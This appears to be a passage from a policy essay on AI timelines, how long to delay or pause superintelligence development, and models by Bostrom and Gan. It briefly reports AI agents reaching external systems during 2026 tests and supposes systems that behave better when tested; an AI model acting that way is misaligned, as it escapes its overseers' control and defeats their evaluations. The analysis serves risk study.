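Even when a mistake isn't fatal, people may not be able to undo it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning. Knowledge is even harder to take back. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that people who have learned to build bombs will always know how.

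In the worked case at the start of this section, waiting paid if it had at least a 9.5 percent chance of exposing a real danger. That figure assumed that nobody could undo the damage. If there is a probability r that people notice the danger after release and withdraw the system before it does any harm, waiting has to expose more than

9.5 / (1 − r) percent

of real dangers to be worthwhile. When r is 50 percent, the threshold is 19 percent. When r is 90 percent, it is 95 percent, and the government should nearly always go ahead and watch what happens.

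Governments and companies can influence r. A hospital can switch off its AI if it keeps staff who can work without it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies. Suppose a further period of testing would expose 15 percent of real dangers, and r is 50 percent for a model on the company's own computers and zero for published weights. The company should offer the model on its own computers now and wait before publishing the weights.

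## Not knowing when dangerous AI will arrive

Forecasters disagree by decades about how much time is left to wait and learn. In November 2026, one well-known group predicted that AI would probably be able to replace the researchers at an AI company in 2027. In a survey published five months earlier, the median expert expected AI to outperform most professionals in 2050.

### What the forecasts predict

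The 2027 forecast comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a *superhuman AI researcher* that year unless someone deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

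The 2050 figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI on sale to the public that does at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

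People often quote the 2050 median without saying that it assumes the AI arrives this century. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the experts' answers imply a probability of about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s.

Metaculus users' forecasts fall in between. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a complicated model car.

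The gap is partly due to different definitions. A laboratory could have a superhuman AI researcher that can't do a lawyer's job, and could keep it secret for months before selling it. But the AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, which requires at least as much skill as the institute's milestone. The project gives such AI at least a 35 percent chance of arriving before 2028, while the experts' answers imply only a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. The project and the experts must therefore also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

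### Why forecasters disagree

Much of the case for an early arrival began with measurements by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and reports each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task can take people before the model's success rate falls below a set level, usually 50 or 80 percent. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR at first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

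Suppose the time horizon is now 16 hours, and AI could do research without people once it could handle a month of full-time work, about 167 hours. Getting there would take 3.4 doublings, or 14 months at the faster rate and 24 at the slower one. If AI needs to handle a year of work instead, it would take 28 or 49 months. Nobody knows which length is right. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists this uncertainty among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, and adds that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough even for coding.

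They moved to 2027 mainly because of a different kind of measurement. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. If faster research leads to better AI, which speeds up research again, the next few years of progress could happen in much less time.

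There are reasons to be cautious about the evidence of acceleration in AI R&D. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

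The result also counts against the forecasters' model. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. When the forecasters keep only the runs that match the new figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. But those runs are few and unusual, and they come from a model that has just made a bad prediction. The forecasters' simpler extrapolations, which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, seem a better guide.

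Naam thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He estimates that AI completes 80 percent of real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tasks give lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, and because an expert who knows a project can do some of them up to ten times faster than the people METR timed.

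AI agents complete some longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate also varied by kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

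AI agents can greatly speed up a company's research even if they fail at most long tasks, because people hand over the parts that agents do well. Naam's figures are therefore compatible with METR's. But Naam's figures make it less likely that a laboratory can do without people in 2027, since AI would then also have to do the parts that agents do badly. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI in METR's latest tests, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent, and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. These estimates seem reasonable, though outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

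### How the dates have moved

In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey a year later, the date was 13 years earlier, in 2047.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In 2025, it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they started writing. In December 2025, the group's new model gave a central date of May 2031 for an *automated coder*, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, and July 2034 for superintelligence. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), the technology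 editor Isshiki attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips that the new model took into account. In February 2026, the group judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's timelines became slightly shorter again in August, and in November all its forecasters chose 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than the automated coder.

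Other forecasters have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and only the leaders of AI companies had tended to overestimate it. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long METR's horizon at 80 percent reliability would be by the end of the year. The medians were between 3 and 4 hours, and a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

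If forecasters made full use of their evidence, nobody could predict the direction of their next revision, because their forecasts would already include any predictable change. A series of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that many of them react too slowly. Zvi makes the same complaint about November's revisions, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. But many of the results in Todd's comparison are benchmark scores and revenues, which are easier to raise than the ability to run a laboratory. The record is a reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't establish that 2027 is right.

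### Planning for more than one date

A median forecast that moves four years in eleven months is a poor basis for a schedule. Suppose dangerous AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in 2 years, a 40 percent chance of arriving in 7 years and a 30 percent chance of arriving in 20 years. Suppose also that a safeguard, such as an inspection agency with trained staff, takes 5 years to build. If the government starts now, the agency will be ready in year 5 and has a 70 percent chance of being in time. Waiting 3 years to start delays the agency to year 8 and lowers that chance to 30 percent.

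There is a 30 percent chance that dangerous AI will arrive before any five-year project can be finished, and preparing for that case requires something quicker, such as emergency powers to halt a training run. A minister who plans for the median or mean arrival time could overlook this risk. The median is 7 years away, which seems to leave two years to spare. The mean is 9.4 years, which makes a three-year wait seem safe, although waiting that long lowers the chance of being ready by 40 percentage points.

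In this example, the government could wait two years without losing anything, but only because AI can arrive on just three dates. If the same probabilities were spread over all the years in between, the government would lose a little with every year of delay.

AI could still arrive early even when forecasts move later. The AI Futures Project told a reader that when its estimates move later, they may also become less certain, because the remaining probability spreads over more years. Zvi concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 might allow, or if it has no fallback in case nothing decisive happens in 2027.

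### The costs of being early

If a government starts early, people may live with rules for years before they need them. In the example, a government that starts now has its safeguard in place 2 years before it is needed if dangerous AI arrives in year 7, and 15 years before if it arrives in year 20. Across all cases, the safeguard is in place but unneeded for an average of 5.3 years, compared with 3.6 years if the government starts in 3 years.

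The early start therefore adds 1.7 years of unneeded burden. Suppose, as before, that a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units and a safeguard lowers its probability by one percentage point if it is ready in time. A timely safeguard is then worth 10 units, and starting now is worth 4 units more than starting later. Leaving aside the cost of building the safeguard, the early start is better if the burden is less than about 2.4 units a year. Most of the burden comes from the case in which AI takes 20 years to arrive, so the government can reduce it by training inspectors and writing tests now but enforcing the rules only when AI is closer.

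Early rules may also be written for the wrong technology. OpenAI has proposed that laboratories compare their models after the first stage of training by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. A regulator who had based rules on perplexity in 2023 would have missed most of that progress.

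A safeguard may be worth starting now even if it could become obsolete. Suppose there is an even chance that a safeguard designed now will be useless in 20 years. Starting now would still protect people in 55 percent of cases, while starting in 3 years would protect them in at most 30 percent. The government should plan to revise the safeguard.

False alarms do harm that is harder to measure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months. The magazine notes that his estimate is an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover. If no such disaster happens by May 2027, many people will remember his estimate as a failed prediction, even though the outcome won't prove him wrong.

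Suppose dangerous AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in 2 years and a 70 percent chance of arriving in 7, and an emergency measure works only if a government adopts it just before the AI arrives. Forecasters who warn only at the later date protect the public in 70 percent of cases. If they warn at both dates, they protect it in 30 percent of cases plus 70 percent multiplied by the chance that the government still listens after a false alarm. Warning twice is better if that chance is above 57 percent. Forecasters can probably raise that chance by stating a probability with each warning and saying in advance what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

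### Whether to give some dates extra weight

People who prepare for dangerous AI sometimes argue that they should act as if it will arrive soon, even if they think it probably won't. If it arrives late, there will be time to correct mistakes, and many other people will have joined the work. If it arrives soon, the few people working on it now will have done most of the preparation.

A simple model shows how strong the argument about other people's work can be. Suppose others spend $1 billion a year on preparation, and each doubling of total spending before AI arrives lowers the risk by the same amount. An extra $1 billion today raises that total by a half if AI arrives in 2 years, a seventh if it arrives in 7 and a twentieth if it arrives in 20. When each case is weighted by its probability, the 2-year case accounts for 64 percent of the expected benefit and the 20-year case for only 8 percent.

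The argument for giving late dates extra weight is that preparation achieves more when it has more time to take effect. A researcher trained now can train others, and an agency gets better with experience. If the contribution of the extra billion grows by 10 percent a year, the share of the benefit from the 2-year case falls to 43 percent, and the share from the 20-year case rises to 27 percent. Both shares are then much closer to the original probabilities of 30 percent each.

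Both calculations assume that the preparation would help on any of the three dates. The inspection agency takes five years to build, so it wouldn't help in the 2-year case, and having less time to correct mistakes in that case is no reason to favour building it. A government should therefore weight each date by its probability and by how much the measure would achieve if dangerous AI arrived then.

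By this standard, an early arrival mostly favours measures that buy time. Zvi has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If he is right, more work on the existing plans has little value in the early case, while delay could have a lot. In the example, a government that could delay the 2-year arrival by three years would have its safeguard ready in every case. Lifland and colleagues similarly say that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 makes it urgent to pause or substantially pace development.

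### Dates or measured capabilities

A government can tie a rule to a date, as the SAFE AI Act does with the measures that take effect after 18 months. Companies then know when to comply, and nobody has to measure AI's capabilities. But the rule will come too late if dangerous AI arrives early, and will burden companies unnecessarily if it arrives late. A rule can instead take effect when AI reaches a measured level of capability, so that its timing depends on how fast the technology advances.

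Waiting for a trigger works only if the measure can be put in place quickly afterwards. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when its horizon reaches a month of work, or 167 hours, and horizons double every four months. A measure that takes six months to introduce needs a trigger at about 59 hours. One that takes five years, or 15 doublings, needs a trigger at 18 seconds, which AI passed years ago. The slow preparations therefore have to start now.

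The choice of measurement matters as much as the number of hours at which a trigger is set. If horizons measured on real work at OpenAI are 33 times shorter than the benchmark extrapolations, the two measures are about five doublings apart. Even if both doubled every four months, a trigger set at the same number of hours would take effect about 20 months later if it used real work.

People can also disagree about whether a threshold has been reached. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI doubling the pace of progress, and the company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it, based on a report from METR, where she works, though not on that project. An estimate of 1.9 with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't establish whether the pace has doubled. The rule has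 to specify what happens when the estimate is that close to the threshold, and who decides.

Measurements may also stop working as AI improves. In May 2026, METR said that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing people on a month-long task means paying each of them for a month. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) doubted that anyone would have good benchmarks for horizons of more than a month. There may also be no time for such tests before a release. For example, METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks.

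Suppose a restriction applies to models with a time horizon of at least 59 hours, but the test is reliable only up to 16. Every model above that limit is recorded as "at least 16 hours", so the restriction never takes effect, even if a model's true horizon is 200 hours. A government can avoid this by restricting any model that reaches the test's limit until someone shows that its horizon is below 59 hours. This would restrict some safe models, but it would give their developers a reason to pay for better tests. Letting developers continue after an inconclusive result would discourage them from doing so. The rule can also include a fixed date on which it takes effect if no model has triggered it sooner.

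### Discounting losses in the distant future

So far, a loss in 20 years has counted as much as the same loss in 2 years. Economists usually discount later losses, as Jones does, but they disagree about the rate. Over long periods, averaging the possible rates gives a very different result from averaging the weights those rates imply for later losses.

At a discount rate r, a loss in t years keeps a share e^(−rt) of its weight. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, a loss in 100 years keeps 37 percent of its weight in one case and 0.1 percent in the other. Its expected weight is therefore about 18 percent, compared with only about 2 percent at the average rate of 4 percent. A government that maximises expected value should use the 18 percent, for the same reason that it should use the ordinary mean of uncertain probabilities. A single rate of 1.7 percent would give the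 same weight, and the equivalent rate gets closer to 1 percent for more distant losses. Weitzman, the economist behind the dismal theorem, argued in 1998 that the lowest possible rate should therefore apply to the very distant future.

If AI arrives soon, the method hardly matters:

| Years until the loss | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average of the two weights | Weight at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
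| 2 | 98% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| 7 | 93% | 61% | 77% | 76% |
| 20 | 82% | 25% | 53% | 45% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.1% | 18% | 2% |

Over a few years, even a rate of 7 percent removes little of the weight, so there isn't much reason to disagree about the rate. At 2 or 7 years, the uncertainty about the arrival date or whether a safeguard works is far larger than the difference between the last two columns.

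The discount rate still affects the size of the loss, because extinction in 2 years would also take away everything people would have enjoyed in later centuries. A benefit of 1 unit a year forever is worth 100 units at a rate of 1 percent and 14 at 7 percent. The average of those two values is 57, but the value at the average rate of 4 percent is only 25. Someone who counts future generations should therefore average the values at the possible rates, rather than use the average rate, even if dangerous AI is two years away.

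## How long to delay when safety progress is unpredictable

When a government delays dangerous AI, researchers have more time to make it safe. But the delay also postpones AI's benefits, and some people die whom AI would have saved. Each year of delay tends to reduce the risk by less than the one before, because less risk remains. The right length of delay therefore depends on how fast research reduces the risk, which nobody knows.

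### When another year stops paying

Suppose a laboratory could launch superintelligence today with a probability P₀ of killing everyone, and safety research lowers that probability at a constant proportional rate k. After t years the remaining risk, P, is P₀e^(−kt). Meanwhile people die of age, disease and other causes at a rate m. The chance that someone alive today lives to see a successful launch at time t is

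e^(−mt) × (1 − P₀e^(−kt)).

Waiting a little longer removes risk at the rate kP. It also costs the lives of people who would have survived the launch, at the rate m(1 − P). Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the loss, so the best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

P = m / (m + k), which happens after ln(P₀(m + k)/m) / k years.

In Bostrom's models people have 40 years left on average, so m, the annual death rate, is 2.5 percent. Suppose P₀, the risk of catastrophe from launching today, is 30 percent. If k is 0.2, the risk falls by 18 percent a year, and the laboratory should launch when the risk reaches 11 percent, after about 5 years. Someone's chance of living to see a successful launch is then 79 percent, compared with 70 percent for a launch today. If k is 1, the risk falls by 63 percent a year, and the best delay, about 2.5 years, raises the chance to 92 percent.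 If k is 0.02, the laboratory should launch at once. Waiting five years would lower the chance from 70 to 64 percent, because more people would die during the delay than the research would save.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast research soon achieves most of the possible safety gains and slow research adds too little to justify waiting. With these figures, no value of k justifies a delay of much more than 5 years, and values below about 0.06 justify no delay.

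As Bostrom notes, Damon Binder published a similar model in 2021, in which the cost of waiting is a background risk to humanity. For someone who counts future generations, that is the better choice of m, since ordinary deaths don't end the species. If other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year, the results change a great deal:

| Safety progress (k) | Launch at, m = 2.5% | Best delay | Launch at, m = 0.1% | Best delay |
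|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30% | none | 4.8% | 92 years |
| 0.2 | 11% | 5 years | 0.5% | 20 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.5 years | 0.1% | 6 years |

At a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, about 40 percent of the people now alive would die during the 20-year delay, and 90 percent during the 92-year one. Two people who agree about the risk and the research can therefore still disagree by decades about how long to delay, if only one of them counts future generations. This difference matters less when research is faster.

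### What the condition leaves out

The simple condition ignores how long people live after a successful launch. Bostrom's full formula counts the years people live both before the launch and after it. The threshold becomes (m − m₁)/(m + k), where m₁ is the death rate after a success. If people live 1,400 years on average after a success, the best delay in the k = 0.2 case hardly changes. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to their lives, the best delay doubles to more than 10 years, because people lose less by waiting.

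The death rate of 2.5 percent is also too high for a short delay. The world loses 170,000 people a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of its population. This rate is lower than 2.5 percent because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. At 0.75 percent, the best delay in the k = 0.2 case is about ten and a half years instead of five. The true figure is slightly lower, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

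Preferences can affect the best delay as much as facts do. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best policy in Bostrom's tables is to launch at once. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, the best policy is to wait 29 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. And if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, the best delay is 4.4 years. Bostrom says such changes do not overturn his basic result that long delays are best only in special cases. That is true of most of his tables, but not when the risk is high and progress is slow.

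The condition also assumes that everyone knows k. Suppose instead that k is equally likely to be 1 or 0.02, and the government has to commit to a fixed delay, with P₀ at 30 percent and m at 2.5 percent again. The best delay is about 2.1 years. If research turns out to be slow, this lowers a person's chance of seeing a successful launch from 70 to 68 percent. If research turns out to be fast, it raises the chance to 91 percent. Waiting two years in vain does little harm, so not knowing k is a reason for a modest delay. Putting the average of the two rates into the formula would give 3.6 years, which is too long.

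### Hurrying to the capability, then pausing

Bostrom doubts that safety progress would be constant. Before anyone has built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once the system exists, they can examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects rapid progress at that point, which slows as researchers solve the easier problems. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and be ready to pause before full deployment.

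In one of his scenarios, the capability is 5 years away, and until then the risk falls by 10 percent a year. After it arrives, the annual rate of decline is 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 10 percent for the next five years and 2 percent from then on. The first four months remove 30 percent of the remaining risk, which would have taken more than three years at the earlier rate. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, so the launch comes after 6.3 years, at a risk of about 15 percent.

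If developers could also reach the capability at once, Bostrom's best plan would be to do so and then pause for 4.1 years. The launch would come more than two years sooner, but his rates imply a risk of about 20 percent instead of 15. Hurrying allows an earlier launch in this scenario, but it doesn't make a launch on a given date safer. A launch after 6.3 years carries a 15 percent risk whether or not developers hurry, because the research they skip before the capability arrives would have reduced risk as fast as the research they do late in the pause.

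Someone prepared to wait longer would do worse by hurrying. After 11.3 years, the risk would be 9 percent if the capability arrived on schedule, but 14 percent if developers had reached it immediately, because they would have used up the productive years of research sooner. Bostrom's advice to hurry therefore suits people who strongly want to avoid delay, such as the old and the sick. His reasons support pausing more than hurrying for someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction.

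He also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is. In this version, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels between 1 and 99 percent. Each time research removes another fifth of the remaining risk, the developers run a test that the system fails with probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone therefore passes four times out of five.

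Even such weak tests help. In the scenario with the capability 5 years away, developers without tests should pause for 1.5 years whatever the true risk, and they launch at an average risk of 15.1 percent. With tests, they pause for 3 years on average and launch at 11.5 percent. The pause averages five months if the starting risk was 1 percent and more than five years if it was 99 percent. In a scenario where the capability already exists, tests instead shorten the average pause by two years and raise the average risk by 1.5 percentage points, because developers can stop waiting once a system has passed several tests. These results assume that the system doesn't behave better during tests.

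### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause that is well timed in theory could go badly in practice. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the most dangerous work into military programmes, with less outside scrutiny. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because officials may always prefer to wait a little longer when the launch date arrives.

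He thinks the safest way to pause is for the leading developer to use up some of its lead. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to become permanent or drive work elsewhere. An international ban with inspections would leave fewer places for the work to go, but for the same reason nobody could restart development if the ban lasted too long.

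Another worry on his list is *overhang*. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, development could leap forward afterward. Gan finds that this leap can be good or bad. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory later passes through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. This result assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. If a rapid advance is more dangerous than the same advance made slowly, the pause could raise the risk.

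### Whose interests the delay should serve

Most early replies to Bostrom's forum post were about his decision to count only people now alive. One reader objected that people want things his calculation omits, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. The reader also expected others to quote the paper in support of acceleration, even though Bostrom disclaims any policy advice. Bostrom answered that he doesn't hold this view of ethics all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that analysing the parts separately helps. He added that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from a shorter delay.

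A second reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on slim hopes of immortality, since their lives were short too, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This shows how much the standard leaves out, because the losses would have included everyone born since. It doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong, since a slim hope of success means a high P, and in many cases waiting would have been the right choice under the formula. A third reader replied that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cited falling birth rates as evidence. But people can have fewer children and still care whether there are any future people.

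Medicine may also advance without superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them would live to see the launch. In one of his scenarios, the capability already exists and the risk starts at 50 percent. The best pause there rises from 1.3 years to 15 if death rates fall to those of healthy young adults and people discount the future at only 1.5 percent. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. For someone who expects one, waiting would therefore be less harmful than it appears in his main tables.

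### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

Bostrom looks for the best date, but a regulator may have to make promises before anyone knows how productive safety research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a preprint from November 2026, Gan asks under what conditions a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly hazard and a limit on how late each new capability arrives. The cap protects the public, and the limit on delay keeps a rival from taking the lead.

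The other main inputs, like the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. A rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A regime in which independent assessors limit each company's risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. Gan models that regime as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce this improvement, a month of safety research using its usual 5 percent of computing power must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. That is equivalent to a k of about 1 a year.

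Gan's cap on the hazard is 4.9 percent a month for three companies together. Without any safety research, operating the most advanced model would create a hazard about 57 times the cap. Research has to halve that hazard 5.8 times to bring it under the cap. With every chip used for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, because 20 times the computing power makes research only 2.7 times as fast. The research therefore takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay.

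That slack depends on Gan's productivity estimate. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, it will take more than 30 months, and no policy can fulfill both promises. Even if research is more productive than that, the laboratory still needs some computing power to develop the model.

Gan's solution is for the laboratory to delay development for a year and put all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The laboratory can keep both promises this way if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, nobody knows whether any policy would work.

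If safety research is 69 percent as productive as assumed, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. If it is fully as productive as assumed, the chance is 2 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of five years' services, all of it in the first 30 months, when they get nothing. The model assumes that a company without customers can pay for computing power that quadruples every year, but it is hard to see how. A regulator confident in the full productivity figure could choose a plan that starts with only seven and a half months of pure safety research. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of five years' services, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent.

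The risk is low because of this particular plan, not because of the cap. A constant hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months would stay within the cap but give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed.

The plan also depends on early research continuing to protect much stronger models. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete, learning first keeps both promises only if research is more productive than Gan assumes. A regulator can avoid breaking the cap by allowing more delay, possibly much more. A laboratory that slows down just enough to obey the cap would be 25 months late instead of 12 if research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months late if it were a quarter as productive.

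### Whether to pause early or late

Gan's results seem to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause at the end. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with the laboratory's research computing power moved to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. A pause helps less the later it starts, and from about month 16 of 18 it adds more danger than it removes if safety research stays at its usual share. By then the current model is already very dangerous, and little development remains for the pause to make safer.

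Gan also assumes, in Bostrom's favour, that stronger models make safety research more productive. If it becomes three times as productive by the end of development, an immediate pause is still best. If half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best time to pause is just after month 9, in the middle of development rather than just before deployment, and the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent instead of 30.

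Bostrom's and Gan's models differ mainly in when the danger begins. In Bostrom's, AI can kill everyone only once someone launches it, so developers can safely study a finished system before launch. In Gan's, a system is dangerous as soon as a laboratory operates it. A late pause is therefore attractive only if developers can contain the system while they study it. In 2026, AI agents reached external systems during tests, which is a reason to do at least some of the waiting earlier.

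### Rivals

A rival reduces how long the leader can delay. If Gan's scenario allowed a delay of 6 months instead of 12, no policy could keep both promises unless research were at least 72 percent as productive as assumed, and learning first would work only if it were at least 91 percent as productive. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, although it expects a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

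Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline. In reality nobody knows when a rival will launch, and the simple condition can include that. Let r be the chance per year that a rival launches first, and Q the probability that its system kills everyone. The leader should then launch when its own risk falls to

(m + rQ) / (m + k + r).

Suppose r is 1, so the rival takes a year on average, and Q is 30 percent, the same as the leader's risk at the start. The best delay falls to about seven and a half months, from 2.5 years when research is fast (k = 1) and from 5 years when it is slow (k = 0.2). The leader then launches at a risk of 16 percent if research is fast and 27 percent if it is slow.

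A more reckless rival shortens the delay further. If k is 1 and the rival's system would be more than 58 percent likely to kill everyone, the leader should launch at once, even at a 30 percent risk. A rival that is always as careful as the leader doesn't shorten the delay at all, because the risk is the same whichever of them launches. So the leader has to know how careful the rival would be, as well as whether it exists and how far behind it is. The leader also has a motive to overestimate the rival's recklessness, because that would justify launching sooner.

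The formula assumes that the rival ignores what the leader does. Gan cites a series of models, beginning with one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, in which each side responds to the other. A rival that sees the leader pause might rush to overtake it, or might feel able to slow down too. If the rival slows down, r and Q both fall and the leader can delay longer.

### Growing out of danger

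Some economists argue for moving faster because the present is itself dangerous. In Bostrom's summary of a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, so they are willing to spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. Faster growth can therefore shorten the dangerous period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the risk at first.

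A later paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), which Gan draws on, applies the distinction between state risk and step risk. Suppose the dangerous period has a state risk of 0.5 percent a year, and the progress needed to end it adds a step hazard of 0.10. If the progress takes 100 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.60 and the probability of catastrophe is 45 percent. If it takes 50 years, the hazard is 0.35 and the probability is 30 percent. The faster path is better unless speeding up raises the step hazard from 0.10 to more than 0.35.

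This reasoning applies to AI in one case of Gan's scenario, where safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a rule that slows development by limiting research computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because state risk builds up for longer.

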